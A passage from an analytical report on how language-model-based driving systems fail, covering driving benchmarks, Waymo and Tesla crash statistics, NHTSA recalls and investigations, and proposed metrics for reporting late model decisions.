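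Besides the refusal to stop described earlier, the tests revealed three kinds of failure that matter for safety:

- **Acting on garbled speech.** "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" reached Gemini as the single word "you", and the system still issued a stop command. That happened to be right, unlike the lane change after Claude's empty transcript.
- **Choosing the wrong kind of action.** GPT-5.2 answered a request to slow down and move to the right lane with a change of speed only.
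- **Acting on a vague remark.** When the speaker said that the vehicle in front was "weird", three of the four models ordered a lane change.

The system should reject a garbled command and ask the speaker to repeat it, because if the model always returns some action, the fault goes unnoticed whenever that action happens to be right. The speakers talked into a laptop in a quiet setting, so road noise could make speech recognition worse.

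### Whether the answer depends on the image

A vision-language model can describe a street convincingly without using the picture. Xie, Kong and colleagues tested this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions about driving scenes. They asked 12 models the same questions with normal images, damaged images and completely black ones.

On multiple-choice questions about how another road user is moving, GPT-4o got 59.0% right with the image and 59.5% with a black image in its place. Humans got 93.3% right with the image. Unlike GPT-4o, the largest version of Qwen2-VL evidently relied on the image, since its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 23.5% without it.

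A model can guess partly because the questions name the camera and the object's position in the picture, and a car in the middle of the front camera's view is usually driving straight ahead. In DriveBench's source data, "going ahead" was the correct answer to 78.6% of the questions about the test car's own next movement. The DriveBench team rebalanced the answers, but a model could still use the position as a clue.

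Because GPT-4o scored the same in each condition, its score is not evidence that it used the images. It may still have used them, since it could have answered different questions correctly in each condition. A team can run the same check on its own model by blanking the camera and counting how many decisions stay the same.

The models often detected image damage but reported it only when the question mentioned it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by up to 14 points when the question named the damage, partly because it then answered that it could not tell. In a car, that answer is more useful than a confident guess because it can trigger a fallback.

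### Knowing the rule and applying it

A model may state the right-of-way rules correctly and still fail to apply them to a junction in an image. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, 2025) introduces DriveQA, a test with questions based on the official driver's handbooks of all 50 US states and Washington, D.C. It also includes pictures of traffic signs and junctions created in CARLA.

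GPT-4o answered 97% of the written questions about junctions correctly when it reasoned step by step and had extracts from the handbooks. With pictures of junctions, it got 51 to 60% right, depending on the type of junction and the camera angle. The two tests used different questions, and only the written one is known to have included handbook extracts, so poor vision may not explain the whole gap. GPT-4o recognised about 94% of the signs, but this fell to 79% when the wrong options were signs of the same category.

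Mini-InternVL, a model with 2 billion parameters, scored 25–28% on junctions, about the same as random guessing. Training on similar pictures raised its score to 74–87%. A small, fast model can therefore learn this skill, at least for the simulated junctions it was trained on.

Both sets of GPT-4o results come from an older generation of models. DrivingBench found a related weakness more recently. In September 2026, three of the four models it tested still failed, in at least two attempts each, to tell which side of a line of cones to drive on. But DrivingBench doesn't test blank images or right of way, so a team should run both DriveBench and DriveQA on the exact model it plans to use.

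### The rates side by side

The table shows failures, so some figures are 100% minus the success rates above. It also includes three results from earlier sections. It leaves out the study by Bao and colleagues because that study has no wrong answers to count.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Rate | Denominator | Setting | Did time run on during inference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramabadran and colleagues | Safety driver brakes before the finish | 10 of 11 | Attempts, in four independent trials | Real car, cone course | Yes |
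| Anvar and colleagues, language model alone | Collision | 6–69% | 100 runs per model and road | Simulated motorway | No |
| Zhao and Wang, after training | Collision or leaving the road | 0–58% | Number of trips not stated | Simulated motorway | Apparently not |
| SWIFT with a delay of 1 s | Route not completed successfully | 99% | 660 runs | Simulated town | Yes, by a fixed delay |
| FlashDrive | Collision | 15% | 100 clips | Scenes rebuilt from recordings | Apparently not |
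| 20 Hz system | Collision with a vehicle | 11.2 per km | Distance driven on 32 short routes | Simulated town | No |
| Feakins and colleagues | Disagreement with a keyword rule | 30–43% | 30 commands per model | Laptop, no driving | Yes, but no car moved |
| Xie and colleagues, GPT-4o | Wrong answer about another road user | 41% | Part of 20,498 questions | Still images | No |
| Wei and colleagues, GPT-4o | Wrong answer about a pictured junction | 40–49% | Part of 448,000 picture questions | Simulated still images | No |

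An average of these rates would be meaningless, because the failures range from a wrong answer in a quiz to a crash. Even within one test, the result depends on which event the tester counts. The Corolla drove 427 m in total over 11 attempts, with ten interventions and no collisions, or 23 interventions and zero collisions per kilometre. The intervention rate is high mostly because the course has a difficult turn right after the start, and the collision rate is zero because the safety driver was attentive.

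A crash rate on real roads also depends on how often each situation occurs:

λ = Σ f_s × p_s

Here λ is the number of crashes per kilometre, f_s is how often situation s occurs per kilometre, and p_s is the probability of a crash each time s occurs. Tests like these estimate p_s for a few situations chosen by the testers, but they don't estimate f_s. Suppose Qwen3's simulated crash rate of 69% held for every real merge. A car that merges once every 20 km would then crash about every 29 km, and one that merges once every 200 km would crash about every 290 km. The simulation doesn't show which of these is closer to the truth.

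The values of p_s would also change on the road. Other drivers brake or swerve to avoid a car that makes a mistake, and a production car has monitors and a fallback, so the values could be lower. They could also be higher, because most of the simulators paused until the model answered, and SWIFT's results show how much a delay can change the rate.

Comparisons within one study are more reliable because they test both versions on the same scenes and use the same definition of failure. Engineers can also turn each reported mistake into a test for their own system. For example, they could delay an answer until a command expires, send the model an empty transcript, or place the car in the rightmost lane and check that it never tries to move further right.

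## Failure rates on public roads

Driving a fleet on public roads shows how often dangerous situations occur, which a simulation can't. Waymo's driverless cars have covered 271 million miles (about 437 million km). But a crash rate calculated over that distance describes the whole car, and a language model may be only a small part of it.

### What the language model does in each company's cars

In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads the company's onboard software, says a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini gives the driving software "hints" about scenes far outside its usual training data. One example is a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision. Thirumalai calls such models "too slow for real-time control" and says they lack the spatial awareness to drive alone. A separate layer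 checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo also uses large models to train smaller ones that run in the car.

Thirumalai is wary of rivals' reliance on one network for everything. "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate," he said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

XPeng's VLA has a more direct role and makes the driving decision itself. NVIDIA's Alpamayo family includes both teacher models and an in-car planner, so a carmaker's use of NVIDIA's software does not show whether a language model helps to drive its cars.

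NHTSA's filings on Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) describe a driver assistance system that relies only on cameras and software. They do not specify whether the software includes a language model, so Tesla's crashes are evidence about learned driving systems in general. Anyone assessing a system from Tesla, Wayve or Li Auto should ask the company whether a language model makes driving decisions, advises on them or only helps with training, and what the car does when the model responds late.

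### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its injury crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault.

| Data | Driverless miles | Crashes with serious injury or death | Crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| To December 2025 | 170.7 million | 92% fewer | 82% fewer (544) |
| To March 2026 | 220 million | 94% fewer | 82% fewer (707) |
| Published September 2026 | 271 million | 95% fewer | 82% fewer (841) |

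The first row comes from Waymo's safety page and the second from EVwire. The third combines Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026), Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) and Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

If 841 fewer injury crashes is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 over the same distance and Waymo had about 185. That is one injury crash every 2.4 million km for Waymo, compared with one every 425,000 km for human drivers.

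The figure for serious crashes is based on very few events. Up to December 2025, Waymo's cars had about three serious crashes, compared with the 38 expected at the human rate. Even if the human rate is exact, the true reduction could be anywhere from 77% to 98%. Waymo's cars have also driven far less than the 8.8 billion miles needed to estimate a death rate to within 20%.

The types of crash matter more for stopping and overtaking than the total does. These counts run to December 2025.

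| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| At intersections, with injury | 262 | 10 |
| With pedestrians, with injury | 66 | 5 |
| Front-to-rear, with injury | 102 | 57 |
| Head-on, with an airbag deployed | 7 | 6 |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car that brakes too late hits the vehicle ahead, and a car that brakes for no visible reason may be hit from behind. The table counts both types together, so it can't show whether late braking is a problem. There are too few head-on crashes to show a difference from human drivers, and city driving includes little overtaking against fast oncoming traffic.

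### How far to trust the comparison

Waymo bases its human benchmark on police reports and raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 73%, rather than 82%.

Most of the difference in crash reduction between cities also comes from the human benchmark. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was similar everywhere, at 0.58 to 0.90 per million miles. The human rate ranged from 1.98 in Phoenix to 7.47 in San Francisco, after adjusting for the districts where Waymo drives most. The reduction was therefore 90% in San Francisco but 64% in Los Angeles. An earlier comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and appeared in a scientific journal.

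Empty cars make injuries less likely. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. This probably isn't the main reason for the lower injury rate, because crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle also fell by 83%.

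The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, found a smaller but still large reduction of 68%. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. Waymo's own page shows 80% fewer injury crashes there, so a city's result can depend on which crashes are counted.

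There is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on city streets. None of it measures what the VLM contributes, because Waymo does not publish a crash rate for the same cars without the VLM.

### Why Tesla's figures don't compare

Most Teslas that use FSD have a driver who must watch the road and intervene when necessary. If drivers prevent 99 of every 100 crashes that FSD would otherwise cause, the published crash rate is one hundredth of what it would be without them. A low rate can therefore reflect good software, attentive drivers or both.

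Tesla's executives have described FSD as up to ten times safer than human driving. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal object to the method behind such claims in a letter that cites a Reuters investigation (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They say Tesla compared its airbag crashes with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader group that includes many milder ones.

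| | Waymo | Tesla's supervised FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Who can prevent a crash | The car, sometimes with remote advice | The car and its driver |
| Roads | City streets in the human benchmark, no freeways | City streets and freeways |
| Crashes counted | Injury or airbag crashes reported to NHTSA | Airbag crashes with FSD active at impact or up to 5 s before |
| Human comparison | Passenger vehicles in the same areas | The average US vehicle, which is older than the average Tesla |

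Tesla's five-second limit excludes some crashes that happen after a driver takes over from a failing system. If FSD moves into the wrong lane and the driver takes control but crashes seven seconds later, Tesla's method leaves that crash out. NHTSA's crash-reporting order includes it, because the order covers crashes in which the system was active at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. Tesla's automatic reports can also fail to arrive if the crash destroys the car's communication equipment.

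Nobody can calculate a crash rate from the federal reports alone, because NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. The senators add that Tesla regularly redacts the details of its crashes.

The same problem affects Tesla's driverless service. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles and is reviewing a petition alleging that they speed in active school zones. The number of cars can't replace distance driven as the denominator of a failure rate, because a car parked all day counts as much as one that drives all day.

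### Stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into a Waymo autonomous vehicle that drove around a stopped school bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The car had come from a side street, passed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and then turned left around it.

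Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The cars had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. An August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, some cars that had stopped or slowed for a school bus drove on because the software wrongly classified them as blocking it. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

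The recall report therefore points to a faulty prediction that triggered the wrong rule. The cars had already reacted to the bus, so faster computation would not have helped. Testing only the component that an update changes is also not enough. The rule against blocking other vehicles existed before this update, but it caused this failure only when the predictions changed.

On November 17, 2025, Waymo finished installing a software correction to stop its vehicles from illegally passing school buses. Austin's school district had cited 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, according to an email from Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect office. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused because it believed the correction was sufficient. By late January, the district had documented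 23 violations, some of them after the recall, according to Education Week (2026).

One of the later cases had a different cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car without passengers stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and nobody crashed.

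Here a person gave the wrong answer, and the car acted on it. The delay did no harm, because a car stopped for a school bus can wait as long as necessary. A language model giving the advice could cause the same failure. A separate check that keeps the car still while the bus's stop arm is extended would guard against both wrong advice and a wrong rule, as long as it detects the arm correctly.

In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the violations NHTSA had identified happened after the correction was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not yet determined what caused them. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software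 Fix* (2026). That does not establish that the violations have stopped, because a citation requires someone to record the violation and the police to act on it.

These counts can't be converted to failure rates without the number of encounters. In Austin, 23 violations would mean a failure rate of 2.3% if Waymo's cars had met stopped school buses 1,000 times, or 0.023% if they had met them 100,000 times. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. A comparison with human drivers would also require the number of times they had encountered one.

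### Floods and construction zones

Two later Waymo recalls also involve unusual scenes. In May 2026 Waymo reported that its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a higher-speed road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Since the cars detected the water, the fault seems to lie in how they responded. In the other recall, cars could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on software to detect such zones. This fix suggests that the cars misread the scene.

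The recall descriptions do not indicate whether the cars used Waymo's VLM, which is meant for such scenes. The VLM may have produced no hint, a late one or a wrong one, or the driving software may have failed to act on a good one. Each failure would need a different fix.

### Red lights, wrong lanes and poor visibility

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas with FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a car drove into an intersection against a red light.

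Some of these cars had first come to a complete stop. They had enough time to brake, so it is more likely that the system misread the light, followed a light meant for another lane or applied the wrong rule. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a problem with how the system interpreted that intersection. Tesla has since taken action there. For cars that did not stop at all, the record does not show whether the system decided too late or missed the light.

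A second group of reports describes cars that crossed into oncoming lanes, sometimes with little warning to the driver. NHTSA is examining whether drivers had enough time to respond. In a supervised car, the driver's reaction time (1.15 s in the UN regulation's model) is part of the time budget. A system that decides quickly but gives no warning can leave the driver too little time to correct it.

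NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare or dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect that its cameras had poor visibility, or it warned the driver only just before impact. In additional crashes identified from Tesla's responses, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The record suggests that the late warnings resulted from a failure to detect the problem rather than from slow computation. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed engineering analysis in March 2026.

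The true number of such crashes may be higher, because NHTSA found that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. In the red-light investigation, Tesla asked for more time because it still had 8,313 records to check by hand for traffic violations (NHTSA, 2026). A manufacturer that has to search its records by keyword to find red-light violations can't easily monitor how often they happen.

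### Emergency stops

Computing delays are most likely to matter when a person appears suddenly. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. Suppose a child appears 8 m ahead of a car driving at 30 km/h. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², it must start braking within 0.44 s to stop in time. At 40 km/h it would have only 0.03 s, too little even for a very fast computer, so it could avoid the collision only if it had been driving more slowly.

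In October 2026 a Tesla travelling at about 70 mph (113 km/h) killed a pedestrian who was crossing a California freeway at night. The driver said FSD was active, but the police had not verified this from the car's data. Dashcam data indicate that the car began to brake and steer away before the impact, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. At that speed, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs 61 m to stop. If the system detected the pedestrian 50 m away, braking alone could not have prevented the collision, even with an instant response. If it detected the pedestrian 100 m away, it had about 1.2 s to start braking, and a longer delay could have made the collision unavoidable by braking alone.

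NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that may have involved driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). One of the latest concerns a car that hit a house in Texas in June 2026 and killed a woman. These investigations are useful for finding causes, but they do not show how common such crashes are.

### Reporting that would reveal late decisions

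Four times from the car's own log would help to separate the possible causes of a crash:

1. When the hazard first became visible in the sensor data.
2. When the software first registered it.
3. When a plan that responded to it was ready.
4. When the brakes or steering acted.

A gap of a second or more between the hazard's appearance and its detection suggests that the system missed or misread the hazard. A long gap between detection and the planner's response points to late computation or to a planner that waited for more evidence. The computing time of each model call would distinguish the two. If the plan was ready in time but kept the car going, the likely cause is a wrong prediction or rule.

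NHTSA already asks for much of this material. In the school-bus investigation, it requested video synchronised with the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users, along with the software version and the time of any request for remote help. It did not ask for computing times or the age of the images used for each decision.

Crash counts, citations and complaints also leave out failures that the car or a person corrected in time. The senators want companies to report distance driven, fleet size, road type, traffic violations and sudden stops. Regulators would need more data than this for cars that use a language model to help make driving decisions.

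| Figure to publish | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Distance by road type, with and without passengers | Whether two fleets' crash rates are comparable |
| Encounters with stopped school buses and red lights, and the number of violations | The failure rate per encounter |
| Overtakes started, aborted and failed | Whether the car can still abort in traffic |
| Late answers per thousand model calls, and the age of each decision when the car acts on it | Whether latency on the road matches the tests |
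| Fallbacks, divided into late, invalid and rejected decisions | Which guard the car depends on, and how often |
| Driver takeovers and remote answers, with response times | How many failures people prevented |
| Whether the car consulted the language model before an incident, and what it answered | Whether the model helped, did harm or played no part |

These figures would be comparable only if companies used the same definitions. A company with a deadline of 100 ms will report more late answers than one with a deadline of 500 ms, even if its cars react sooner. Each company would have to publish its deadlines and what its cars do when they miss one. Companies should also break down the rate of late answers by situation, because a fleet that spends most of its time on quiet streets could have a low average and still answer late at busy junctions.
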